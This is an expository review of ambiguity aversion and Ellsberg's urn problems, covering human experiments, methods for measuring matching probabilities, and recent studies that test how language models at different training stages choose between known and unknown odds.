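# How post-training, chain-of-thought reasoning and persona prompts change language models' attitudes to ambiguity

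## Known odds, unknown odds and the stages of training a language model

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, many people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, even though they have no reason to think the second urn holds fewer red balls. Economists and psychologists have studied this preference in people since the 1960s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about matters where some of the odds are unknown, such as investments and medical treatment, and researchers have begun to test them on the urn problems. A model's answers depend partly on how its developers trained it, so the research needs to establish both how models treat unknown odds and which stage of training produces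 this behavior.

In this literature, risk means a choice in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as at a roulette wheel. Ambiguity means a choice in which some of those probabilities are unknown, as with a new drug that few patients have taken. Someone who takes a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100 is risk averse, but that choice doesn't show their attitude to ambiguity, because the odds are known. The expected-value rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the larger total. Under this rule the coin toss is worth $50, so it is the better option. The rule can't be applied to an ambiguous bet until the chooser supplies the missing probabilities. An ambiguity-neutral chooser does this and then treats the supplied probabilities exactly like known ones. An ambiguity-averse chooser will give up something, such as money or a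 slightly better chance of winning, to have known odds.

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that ambiguity should make no difference. He set out axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if every uncertain event had a single probability.

### Ellsberg's two problems

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not follow Savage's axioms of rational choice and do not wish to.

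One of the problems uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Most of the people Ellsberg questioned chose to draw from Urn II when betting on red, and chose it again when betting on black. If these are real preferences and not ways of breaking a tie, the choice on red implies that the chance of red in Urn I is below one half, and the choice on black implies the same for black. No probability fits both choices, because every ball in Urn I is red or black and the two chances must add up to one.

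The better-known problem uses a single urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chooser decides between A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | unknown, 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | unknown, 1/3 to 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

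The most common answers are A over B and D over C. If the chooser assigns probability b to black, yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Choosing A over B means that b is less than 1/3. Bet C wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b), or 1 − b, so choosing D over C means that 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, and therefore that b is greater than 1/3, which contradicts the first choice. The two choices also violate Savage's axioms, which imply that an outcome on which two bets pay the same should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same on yellow, as do C and D. Without the yellow column, C is identical to A and D is identical to B, so a chooser who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

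Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern. Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less wants the higher chance of winning, however much they dislike gambling.

Ellsberg offered a rule that does produce the usual choices. The chooser makes a best guess at the unknown proportions, works out the worst case that the known facts allow, and takes a weighted average of the two, giving the guess more weight the more they trust it. Suppose the best guess is 30 balls of each colour and its weight is one quarter. A then scores 0.33 and B scores 0.08, because in the worst case the urn holds no black balls. C scores 0.42 and D scores 0.67. Any weight below one on the guess leads to the same choices.

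### How common the pattern is in people

Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns and recorded the share of subjects in each who were classed as ambiguity averse. The median was 58.5 percent and the mean 56.6. The published version of the survey covers 39 experiments, and Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite it as finding that slightly more than half of subjects are ambiguity averse. The shares ranged from 8 to 93 percent and varied with the design of the experiment. In experiments that checked for a strict preference, for example by paying more on the ambiguous bet, the average fell to 51.2 percent.

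Their own experiment was stricter still, and used an urn of 30 marbles. In one version, 9 were green and the other 21 were yellow or blue in unknown proportion. Someone with no reason to favour yellow or blue would expect 10.5 of each, so betting on green meant choosing a 30 percent chance of winning over an estimated 35 percent chance. Each person made a single decision. About 40 percent were classed as ambiguity averse, and about 25 percent chose the ambiguous bet when they had reason not to.

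Ambiguity aversion also depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and on how likely it is. In experiments with more than 500 participants, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) found aversion for moderately likely gains, but neutrality or even a taste for ambiguity for losses and for unlikely gains, and they called ambiguity aversion the exception.

People differ more than averages like these show. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, surveyed 2,177 Dutch adults up to six times between 2018 and 2021. Respondents chose between a lottery with stated odds and an ambiguous bet on the stock market, for instance that €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam index would be worth at least €1,100 six months later. By varying the lottery's odds, the researchers estimated each person's matching probabilities (the known chance of winning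 that the person finds as good as a given ambiguous bet). They sorted the sample into four types. About 30 percent were close to neutral, 27 percent were averse, 23 percent tended to prefer ambiguity, and 20 percent answered too erratically to reveal much about their attitudes. These attitudes seem to last. The raw correlation between a person's ambiguity aversion in the first three surveys and the last three was only 0.25, but after a correction for measurement error the earlier estimates predicted the later ones almost one for one. The near-neutral group was also the most numerate and the most educated, with 56 percent holding a tertiary degree, compared with 33 percent of the averse group.

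*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division among 154 people who each made 50 investment choices. The task presented the three-colour problem as a portfolio choice. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and two others shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportion. A model with a single fixed set of probabilities better explained the choices of 44.8 percent of subjects, while a model that can put extra weight on the worse of the two unknown outcomes did better for 42.9 percent. On average, the aversion to ambiguity was mild.

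So there is no single human pattern for a language model to match. A model that always chose the urn with known odds would be more uniform in its choices than any of the 40 samples in the survey.

### Is the aversion a mistake?

Ellsberg gave people time to reflect, pointed out that their choices conflicted with the axioms, and found that some of them, including Savage, kept to those choices anyway.

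The decision theorist Howard Raiffa felt the same inclination but argued that one should resist it. In his argument, a bettor tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black, then draws a ball from Urn I. If r is the unknown share of red balls in the urn, the chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half whatever r is. Anyone free to pick the colour can therefore turn the unknown urn into a known even chance at no cost. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin changes the problem.

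In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) had subjects choose between an urn with equal numbers of balls in two colours and an urn with an unknown mixture. Two balls are drawn from the chosen urn, with the first put back before the second draw, and the subject wins if the colours match. The evenly filled urn gives a chance of exactly one half, and any other mixture gives a higher chance. With 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, for example, it is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 percent. The unknown urn therefore never has worse odds, yet 55 percent of a representative American sample of 708 preferred the known one. The researchers found that misunderstanding was not the main cause, and concluded that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake and not from fear of a worse result.

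Kuzmics and colleagues found a related result in a much smaller group. Subjects could bet on white, with a 49 percent chance of winning, or on green or yellow in an urn of unknown mixture. Before seeing two sample draws from the unknown urn, they had to state how they would bet after each possible sample. Of 27 subjects, 17 would bet on white both after green then yellow and after yellow then green. Those two samples are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so betting on green after one and yellow after the other wins half the time, which makes betting on white after both an inferior plan. Standard theories of ambiguity aversion rule out such plans just as firmly as Savage's theory does, yet 18 of the 27 subjects chose one.

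A different defence is that people in these experiments are wary of someone who knows more than they do. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, points out that the experimenter usually knows what is in the urn, and that it is usually sensible not to bet against someone better informed. When Chen removed the experimenter's advantage but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. Koundouri, Pittis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Ignorance as an Explanation of Ambiguity Aversion and Ellsberg Choices*, also attribute the aversion to people's feeling that they know too little. They propose a training procedure that may reduce it, based on imagining how things might have been otherwise.

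But the evidence on suspicion is mixed. Oechssler and Roomets used a machine to fill their urn. The balls bounced off nails that the subjects had hammered in, so nobody could know the contents beforehand. Ambiguity aversion was about as common as in a comparison group where a person could have rigged the urn. Chen objects that the instructions stressed how unpredictable the contents would be, which may itself have made people avoid the urn.

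This disagreement affects what to expect from a trained model. If ambiguity aversion is a reasoning error, training that improves reasoning should remove it. If it is a sensible habit of caution towards better-informed parties, a model could become better at reasoning and still keep it.

### How developers make a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it a very large amount of writing, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. Its training data include cautious investment advice, proverbs such as "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" and many expressions of worry about the unknown, all of which could push its answers towards known odds. The data also include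 decades of textbooks that describe Ellsberg's urns and most people's preference for the one with known odds. A base model could reproduce that answer simply because it so often follows the question.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good replies. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers a question where a base model might only continue the text. The effect on its attitude to ambiguity should depend on the kind of replies used. Worked solutions to probability exercises would teach it to assign probabilities and calculate, while replies in the tone of a prudent adviser would teach it to favour the option with known odds.

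Preference training uses judgements of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score replies. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring reply grows with the gap d between the two scores, usually as 1/(1 + e^−d), so a gap of one point corresponds to 73 percent. Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. Judges may favour a reply that shows a correct calculation, or one that sounds careful and avoids gambling on the unknown. Preference training can also narrow the range of a model's answers, so that a model that slightly favoured the known urn now chooses it almost every time.

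Developers make a reasoning model by training it to write out a chain of thought before it answers, often by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics and programming. This stage has the most obvious link to the expected-value rule because it trains the model to calculate. Given Urn I, such a model may write that red and black are equally likely for all anyone knows, and assign each a probability of one half. But Ellsberg's problems have no agreed correct answer for the training to reward, and a long chain of thought can also include worst cases and doubts about who filled the urn.

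### Two rival hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that post-training moves models towards the expected-value rule. Under risk, they should choose the option with the higher expected value more often. Under ambiguity, they should become neutral, replacing the unknown probability with a best guess and calculating as before. The rival hypothesis is that post-training preserves or strengthens the caution found in human writing, because the people who write and judge replies favour prudence. Models should then keep choosing known odds even when the expected payoff is lower.

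In Ellsberg's original problems, the two hypotheses can be hard to tell apart, because a model that guesses equal proportions has no reason to prefer either bet and may still take the known one. Making the known bet slightly worse distinguishes them. If the urn of 90 balls holds 27 red ones instead of 30, red wins 30 percent of the time, while an even split of the other 63 balls would give black a 35 percent chance. The first hypothesis then predicts a bet on black, and the second predicts a bet on red.

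Neither has to hold for every stage. Preference training could make a model more cautious, and training to reason could then undo the change. A model's attitude to risk is also not enough to infer its attitude to ambiguity, because it may follow the expected-value rule whenever the odds are stated and still avoid every bet whose odds are not stated.

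## What a choice between urns can reveal about a model

Suppose a language model can draw one ball from either of two urns and wins $30 if the ball is red. Each urn holds 100 balls, all red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each. The unknown urn holds at least 30 of each, and the model is told nothing else about the mix, so the chance of drawing red from it is between 0.3 and 0.7. A chooser with no reason to expect more balls of one colour would estimate this chance at 0.5, which gives both bets an expected value of $15.

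Such a tie is not settled by the expected-value rule or by expected utility theory, which counts each payoff by its worth to the chooser instead of in dollars. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that when several options share the highest expected utility, the theory permits any of them. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023) show in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?* that anyone who follows the theory and has no favourite colour is indifferent between Ellsberg's known and unknown urns, however many balls the unknown one holds. So a model that picks the known urn in 1,000 trials out of 1,000 violates neither the rule nor the theory. It may be ambiguity averse, or it may break ties in favour of the option with the fuller description.

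The simplest measure in this research is the known-urn rate, the share of trials in which a model picks the urn with stated contents. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with urns of equal expected value. A rate near 100 percent in such a test shows that the model regularly picks the known urn, but not that it would give anything up for known odds. A rate near 50 percent is also hard to interpret, because an indifferent model and a confused one can both produce it.

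### Putting a price on known odds

One way to break the tie is to raise the unknown urn's prize until the chooser switches to it. An expected-value chooser switches as soon as the prize passes $30. A chooser who judges each bet by its worst case treats the chance of red as 0.3, and so holds out until the prize reaches 15 / 0.3, or $50. A milder pessimist might put a weight of 0.75 on the worst case and 0.25 on the best. That gives 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4, and a switch at 15 / 0.4, or $37.50. (This way of weighing the worst case against the best goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. It differs slightly from Ellsberg's rule, which weighs the worst case against a best guess.)

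At $30, all three choosers may take the known urn. At $31 the expected-value chooser no longer takes it, and at $40 the milder pessimist doesn't either. A single offer at $31 is therefore enough to show whether a chooser took the known urn only to break a tie, while a series of offers measures how strong the preference is.

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people facing Ellsberg's urns may have no ranking of the bets at all. *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) presents this reading alongside the usual one. Someone who can't rank the bets might stay with the known urn at $31 without preferring it. We could detect this by adding a dollar to the known urn and seeing that it doesn't settle the choice either.

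The prize at which a chooser switches also depends on their attitude to risk. The figures above assume that every extra dollar is worth the same. If the milder pessimist instead values money by its square root, and so dislikes risk, their switching point rises from $37.50 to about $47, even though their attitude to the unknown odds is the same. This is a serious problem for comparing training stages. If preference training made a model more risk averse and changed nothing else, its switching point could rise, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had become more averse to ambiguity.

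Matching probabilities avoid the problem. The researcher keeps both prizes at $30 and varies the number of red balls in the known urn until the chooser finds the two bets equally good. Since both bets pay the same, how much the chooser values money doesn't affect the comparison.

| Chooser | Switches when the unknown urn pays | The same, if money counts by its square root | Matching probability |
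| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the best guess of 0.5 | just over $30 | just over $30 | 0.5 |
| Weight 0.75 on the worst case | $37.50 | $46.88 | 0.4 |
| Worst case only | $50 | $83.33 | 0.3 |

### Finding the switching point

Researchers usually measure people's matching probabilities with a list of choices. In *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, Henkel (2022) had people choose between a bet on the weather and a lottery whose chance of winning rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. If someone preferred the weather bet to a 40 percent lottery but not to a 45 percent one, Henkel recorded a matching probability of 42.5 percent. With steps this wide, a neutral chooser facing the two urns could be recorded at either 47.5 or 52.5 percent, so a small departure from 50 percent is weak evidence that a chooser is not neutral.

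Participants gave only their switching point, and the computer filled in the other rows, so they could not switch back and forth. A researcher can ask a model about each row separately and check whether it switches only once. Tak and colleagues ran a similar check under risk. They offered models $20 for certain or a lottery paying $30 or $10, varied the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, and marked down any model that switched more than once.

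A series of choices that adapts to earlier answers needs fewer questions. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) used decks of red, black and white cards in a version of Ellsberg's three-colour problem, and changed the share of red cards after each answer. If someone bets on black when one third of the cards are red, on red when five twelfths are, and on red again when three eighths are, they switch from black to red somewhere between one third and three eighths. Three answers narrow the switching point to one of eight intervals.

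Binmore and colleagues found the share of red cards at which people switch between betting on red and betting on black, and the share at which they switch between "not red" and "not black". A neutral chooser who expects equal numbers of black and white cards switches at one third both times. For someone who puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, the switching points are 20 percent and about 43 percent. The researchers had expected to measure how far ambiguity aversion pulls people from the neutral answer, but the assumption of equal chances predicted choices substantially better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. A model with a high known-urn rate may not have a low matching probability.

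In an adaptive series, people may give false answers to get better bets later. A researcher can remove this risk with a model by starting a new conversation for each question.

### Both colours, and more than two

The test must offer bets on both colours, because a matching probability of 0.4 for red may only reflect a belief that the urn holds few red balls. In that case, the matching probability for black should be about 0.6. An ambiguity-averse chooser's two matching probabilities add up to less than one.

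Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, turned this idea into two indices that work even when the researcher doesn't know what the chooser believes. The method divides the possibilities into three events, of which exactly one will happen. For an urn, these could be drawing red, black or yellow. The researcher finds six matching probabilities, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. If m<sub>s</sub> is the average for single colours and m<sub>c</sub> the average for pairs, the indices are

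b = 1 − m<sub>c</sub> − m<sub>s</sub>

a = 3 × (1/3 − (m<sub>c</sub> − m<sub>s</sub>))

Index b measures ambiguity aversion. It is 0 for someone neutral to ambiguity, positive for someone averse to it and negative for someone who likes it. Index a measures insensitivity to likelihood, the tendency to treat all uncertain events as about equally likely. It is 0 for someone who responds fully to differences in likelihood and 1 for someone who values a bet on two colours no more than a bet on one.

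Beliefs cancel out of both formulas. If a neutral chooser gives red a chance of 0.6, black 0.3 and yellow 0.1, its single-colour figures average one third and its pair figures average two thirds. These averages are the same for every neutral chooser, so both indices are zero.

An urn of 100 balls, with at least 20 each of red, black and yellow, illustrates how the indices separate different choosers. The chance of drawing any one colour is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the chance of drawing either of any two colours is between 0.4 and 0.8.

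| Chooser | m<sub>s</sub> | m<sub>c</sub> | b (aversion) | a (insensitivity) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 0.5 on the worst case | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weight 0.75 on the worst case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst case only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For choosers of this type, Henkel gives the general relations b = (2α − 1)ε and a = ε, where α is the weight on the worst case and ε is the width of the range of probabilities the chooser considers. The range here is 0.4 wide for every bet, so the last three choosers are equally insensitive.

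A single bet can give the wrong impression of a chooser who weighs the best and worst cases equally. This chooser prefers the unknown urn to a known 35 percent chance when betting on one colour, and so seems to like ambiguity. If the bet covers two colours, the same chooser seems to dislike ambiguity, taking a known 65 percent chance over the unknown urn. In the two-colour urn from the start of the section, the matching probability would be 0.5 and the chooser would look neutral, so two-colour tests can't detect insensitivity.

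The insensitivity and aversion indices move separately in people. In Henkel's study, 126 participants, nearly all students, bet on changes in temperature. For bets four days ahead, insensitivity averaged about 0.5 and aversion was −0.13, meaning that participants slightly preferred ambiguity. For bets eight weeks ahead, insensitivity rose to about 0.66 and aversion barely changed. Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure also made people less sensitive to likelihood but no more averse to ambiguity.

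Training could have similarly uneven effects on a model. If post-training moves models towards the expected-value rule, both indices should approach zero. But practice in probability might only make a model better at distinguishing likely from unlikely events, which would reduce a and leave b unchanged. The known-urn rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes.

Complexity may also cause a preference for the known urn. An unknown urn of 100 red and black balls can have any of 101 compositions, and a chooser may avoid it because it is hard to think about. Aydogan and colleagues found signs that both complexity and ambiguity influence people's choices. People tended to prefer larger unknown urns to smaller ones, except when the small urn held a single ball. In each of these urns, the chance of drawing a given color can be as low as 0 or as high as 1, so a rule based only on the worst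 and best cases can't explain a preference for one size over another.

One control is an urn filled by a stated lottery. A machine picks a number from 0 to 100, each equally likely, and puts in that many red balls and enough black ones to make 100. The chance of drawing red is one half, so the choice involves risk rather than ambiguity, but this urn is about as complicated as the unknown one. A model that avoids it too may be responding to complexity more than to ambiguity.

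### Problems peculiar to language models

Many models favour an option because of its position or label. If the known urn always comes first, a model that always picks the first option has a known-urn rate of 100 percent. Swapping the order in half the trials lowers the rate to 50 percent, which looks like indifference, so researchers need to report the rate for each order as well as the average. In one consistency test, Tak and colleagues asked every question twice, reversing the options the second time, and counted a model as consistent only if it chose the same option both times. Helzner's urn experiments presented each of 100 problems in three orders.

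Repeated answers from one model are also not equivalent to answers from many people. If 58 percent of a human sample is ambiguity averse, that figure describes how people differ, whereas a model that picks the known urn in 58 percent of trials is a single chooser giving varying answers to the same question. If a model makes the same choice in 90 percent of a thousand runs of one prompt, that rate is accurate to within about two percentage points, but it does not show how the model would answer if the question were worded differently. To support a general claim, a study needs many wordings and several models, and its margin of error should reflect how many of each it has. By this standard, 100 problems, each presented in three orders, are closer to 100 observations than to 300.

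The variation between answers depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a model has only two possible answers, and its internal score for "known urn" exceeds its score for "unknown urn" by d, it picks the known urn with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−d/T</sup>), where T is the temperature. With d at 0.4, the rate is 60 percent at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.2, and 100 percent at zero. The same slight preference can therefore look like near-indifference or total aversion to the unknown urn, depending on the temperature.

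Real models don't always respond to temperature so neatly. Helzner tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on urn bets, some with known odds and some with partly unknown ones. Temperature affected how closely the models' choices tracked expected utility in only two of the four combinations of model and task. For GPT-4o on insurance claims, the choices tracked expected utility less closely as the temperature rose. As Helzner stresses, these results are not evidence about ambiguity aversion, because the analysis gives every bet a single probability and pools the known odds with the unknown ones. Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because OpenAI allowed temperatures up to 2 and Anthropic only up to 1.

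Models sometimes refuse to choose, or deny that they have preferences. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, a choice with no risk or ambiguity, in which it could answer $20, $30 or "Indifferent". The model wrote in its chain of thought that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, that the user might be testing it, and that "Indifferent" was probably correct. It then answered $30. When such a model answers "Indifferent", it may not rate two bets as equally good, and its chain of thought may not match its final choice.

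Leaving refusals out of the count can distort the result. Suppose a model picks the known urn 45 times in 100 trials, picks the unknown urn 15 times and refuses 40 times. It picked the known urn in 75 percent of its answers, but that rate could have been anywhere from 45 to 85 percent if it had answered every time. Refusals matter most when researchers compare training stages, because a base model may fail to give a readable answer where a preference-trained model declines to gamble. Helzner recorded unreadable answers as missing instead of guessing what they meant, and had only one among 3,000 urn choices.

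A model may also recognise the puzzle. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests ambiguity aversion with a question Ellsberg designed in 1961, so a model could repeat the textbook answer, or the argument that this answer is inconsistent, without having any general attitude to unknown odds. Changing the numbers helps distinguish recall from a general attitude, especially if the change makes the familiar answer costly. So does a new setting, such as a choice between a supplier with a long delivery record and one with almost none, provided the question still specifies what the chooser knows about the odds.

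### What an adequate test needs

The studies in the following sections differ in how many of these problems they address. A test that could establish ambiguity aversion in a model, and measure a change in it, would have the following features:

- The ambiguous bet is better than the known one on any reasonable best guess, at least in some trials, so that choosing known odds costs something.
- The prizes are equal and the known chance varies in small steps, which yields a matching probability.
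- Bets are available on every colour, and preferably on pairs of colours too.
- Some questions have known odds on both sides. A model that doesn't prefer 60 winning balls to 50 hasn't understood the task, and a complicated urn with known odds shows whether complexity is the cause.
- The order and labels of the options vary, as do the wording and the story.
- The researchers report the temperature and count refusals separately, and they use the same questions and scoring for every training stage they compare.

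The one essential requirement for claiming that a model is strictly ambiguity averse is evidence that it chooses the known odds even when it must give something up to do so. Without that evidence, the model may be indifferent between the urns and pick the known one every time only to break the tie. A study that meets this requirement but uses only one wording can establish an aversion in that setting, but not a general trait of the model.

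## Experiments that put Ellsberg's urns to language models

In the urn experiments run so far, most language models pick the urn with known contents almost every time, far more often than people do. None of these experiments reports what happens when picking that urn means giving something up, such as part of the prize. The pattern could therefore be ambiguity aversion or just a consistent way of breaking ties.

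*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) reports one of the earliest tests. The researchers gave GPT-4 Ellsberg's problem and the Allais paradox, a set of choices with known odds in which many people violate expected utility theory. GPT-4 avoided the violation in the Allais paradox but made the usual human choices in Ellsberg's problem, so its behavior under risk was a poor guide to its behavior under ambiguity. When the researchers added general principles of rational choice to the prompt, GPT-4 stopped making the usual human choices in Ellsberg's problem.

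Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, gave ChatGPT 18 tests of bias. According to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, ChatGPT showed some biases, including ambiguity aversion and overconfidence, but not others, such as the sunk cost fallacy. A list of which biases are present is too coarse for our purposes, because a model could count as ambiguity-averse whether it slightly favored known odds or would give up half the prize for them.

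Three later projects, all published in 2026, allow a closer look.

| Study | Models | Winning colors | Order of options | Cost of choosing known odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Behavioral Economics of AI* | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and eight others | Red and black | Known urn always first | None |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1, Olmo3-7B | Red only | Random | None |
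| Helzner | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Several, with different prizes | Three shuffled orders | Varies, but the analysis does not isolate it |

### Both colors, with the known urn first

*Behavioral Economics of AI* uses a close version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Urn C has a known mix of red and black balls, Urn U has an unknown mix, and each holds 100 balls. The model chooses which urn to draw from if red wins $20, then chooses again if black wins $20. The researchers put both choices in one prompt, sent it to each model 100 times, and treated each reply as a separate participant. They classed a reply as human-like if it departed from expected utility theory as most people's answers do, which here means choosing Urn C both times.

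GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the usual human answer in all 400 replies. This was the only one of the study's 16 questions on which all four models did so every time.

The researchers also tested eight smaller or older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2 70B, but they give exact shares only for the four large ones. They report that larger and newer models tend to answer questions about preferences more like people do. That finding is an average over six questions, only one of which involves ambiguity, so it doesn't show how the other eight models answered the urn question.

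Asking about both colors rules out the explanation that the models chose Urn C because they expected Urn U to hold few red balls. A model with that expectation would have switched to Urn U when black was the winning color, and none of the four did. But the two answers aren't independent. The model gives both in a single reply, with a short explanation after each, so after justifying Urn C for red it may repeat itself for black. Asking about each color in a separate conversation would remove this problem.

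The fixed order is a more obvious weakness, since a model that always took the first option would get the same score. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on another question in the same two-part format, all four models chose a sure $500, listed second, over an even chance of $1,000 every time. But a slight preference for the first option could still decide the choice when two options are almost equally attractive, as urns with equal prizes may be.

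The study's questions about risk also indicate that some models may be cautious only when caution doesn't lower their expected winnings. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always chose a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000, which has the same expected value. Yet they also always accepted a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, which is worth $5 on average. Claude 3 Opus accepted that bet in 34 percent of replies and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 12 percent. The two questions differ in other ways, including the chance of a loss, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B would have stayed with Urn C if it had paid $19 instead of $20.

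The perfect score may also overstate how strongly the models favored Urn C. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5 and used a common cut-off that discards the less likely tokens once the most likely ones account for 90 percent of the probability. If a model gave "Urn C" more than 90 percent at this setting, it could never give the other answer. By the temperature formula in the previous section, odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 correspond to odds of 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1. A model that would choose Urn C only about 75 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off, could therefore choose it 100 times out of 100 in this experiment. The models may have favored Urn C much more strongly than that, but we can't tell from the score alone.

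### Random order, with one color

Tak and colleagues had models choose between a "known urn" with 25 red and 25 black balls and an "unknown urn" with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Both urns paid the same prize, for instance $30, if the ball drawn was red. To remove the problem of order, the researchers listed the two urns in random order. They also varied the prize and drew the wording from a set of templates. All the models had weights that anyone can download. Olmo3-7B came in a Think version, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct version, which doesn't.

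Most of the models chose the known urn at close to the maximum rate, far above typical human levels. There were two exceptions.

Olmo3-7B Instruct's choices largely followed the order in which the options appeared, which at first made it look neutral to ambiguity. *Behavioral Economics of AI* used a fixed order, under which the same pattern would have looked like complete ambiguity aversion.

Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic and varied substantially depending on whether reasoning was on or off. The smaller Qwen3-4B strongly favored the known urn with reasoning on. Olmo3-7B Think must also have favored it, because steering the model towards sadness moved its choices closer to neutrality. So reasoning does not eliminate the preference. But comparing the two versions of Olmo3-7B can't show whether reasoning strengthens it, because the Instruct version failed to respond to the task.

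The researchers had the models produce the most likely token at every step, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. Repeating a prompt would have repeated the answer, so the differences between trials came from the wording, the order and the prize. A rate near 100% means that a model chose the known urn under almost all of these variations. The preference could still be weak, because at a temperature of zero even a slight preference decides the answer.

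The researchers varied the prize because studies of people have found stronger ambiguity aversion at higher stakes. This doesn't help with the problem, because the prize rose by the same amount in both urns. A chooser who gives red an even chance in the unknown urn would be indifferent at $10 and at $100. To measure how much money a model would give up for known odds, the researchers would have had to raise only the unknown urn's prize.

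Two smaller problems would have been easy to fix. Only drawing a red ball won, so a low estimate of the number of red balls in the unknown urn could also explain the choices, although nothing in the prompt suggests that the number is low. The urns' names may also have influenced the answers. "Known" has better associations than "unknown" in most writing, and a model could choose an urn for its name without comparing the odds, so neutral names such as C and U are safer.

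The same study shows that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, follows the expected-value rule closely when the odds are stated. It switches from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble becomes worth more. The researchers count its preference for the known urn as a departure from this otherwise rational behavior. But the model could also be following the expected-value rule in both tasks and breaking a tie in favor of the known urn, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

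Even the tie-breaking account may not apply to models that did not reason, because their choices between sure amounts and gambles often barely responded to expected value. A model that makes little use of stated odds may prefer the known urn because of the prompt's wording.

### Bets of unequal value

The urn bets in Helzner's *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) differ in value, which avoids the problem of constant ties. (SEU stands for subjective expected utility, the theory in which a chooser supplies any missing probabilities.) The experiment gives GPT-4o 30 gambles on urns of 60 to 120 balls, with prizes from $0 to $3 depending on the color drawn. Eight of the descriptions give the number of balls of every color. Another 12 only limit some of the numbers, with phrases such as "at least", and the last 10 give the number for a single color, as in Ellsberg's problem with 90 balls.

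GPT-4o first wrote an assessment of each gamble, then chose from menus of two to four gambles. It answered 100 problems in three shuffled orders at each of five temperatures, for 1,500 choices in all.

Helzner uses a number, α, to measure how closely the model's choices follow expected utility. If one gamble's expected utility exceeds another's by Δ, the odds of choosing the better one are e<sup>αΔ</sup> to 1. When α is 0 the choice is random, and when α is large the model almost always picks the better gamble. The median estimate for GPT-4o fell from about 110 at a temperature of zero to 52 at a temperature of 1.5. For two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.02, this means the model would choose the better one 74 percent of the time instead of 90 percent.

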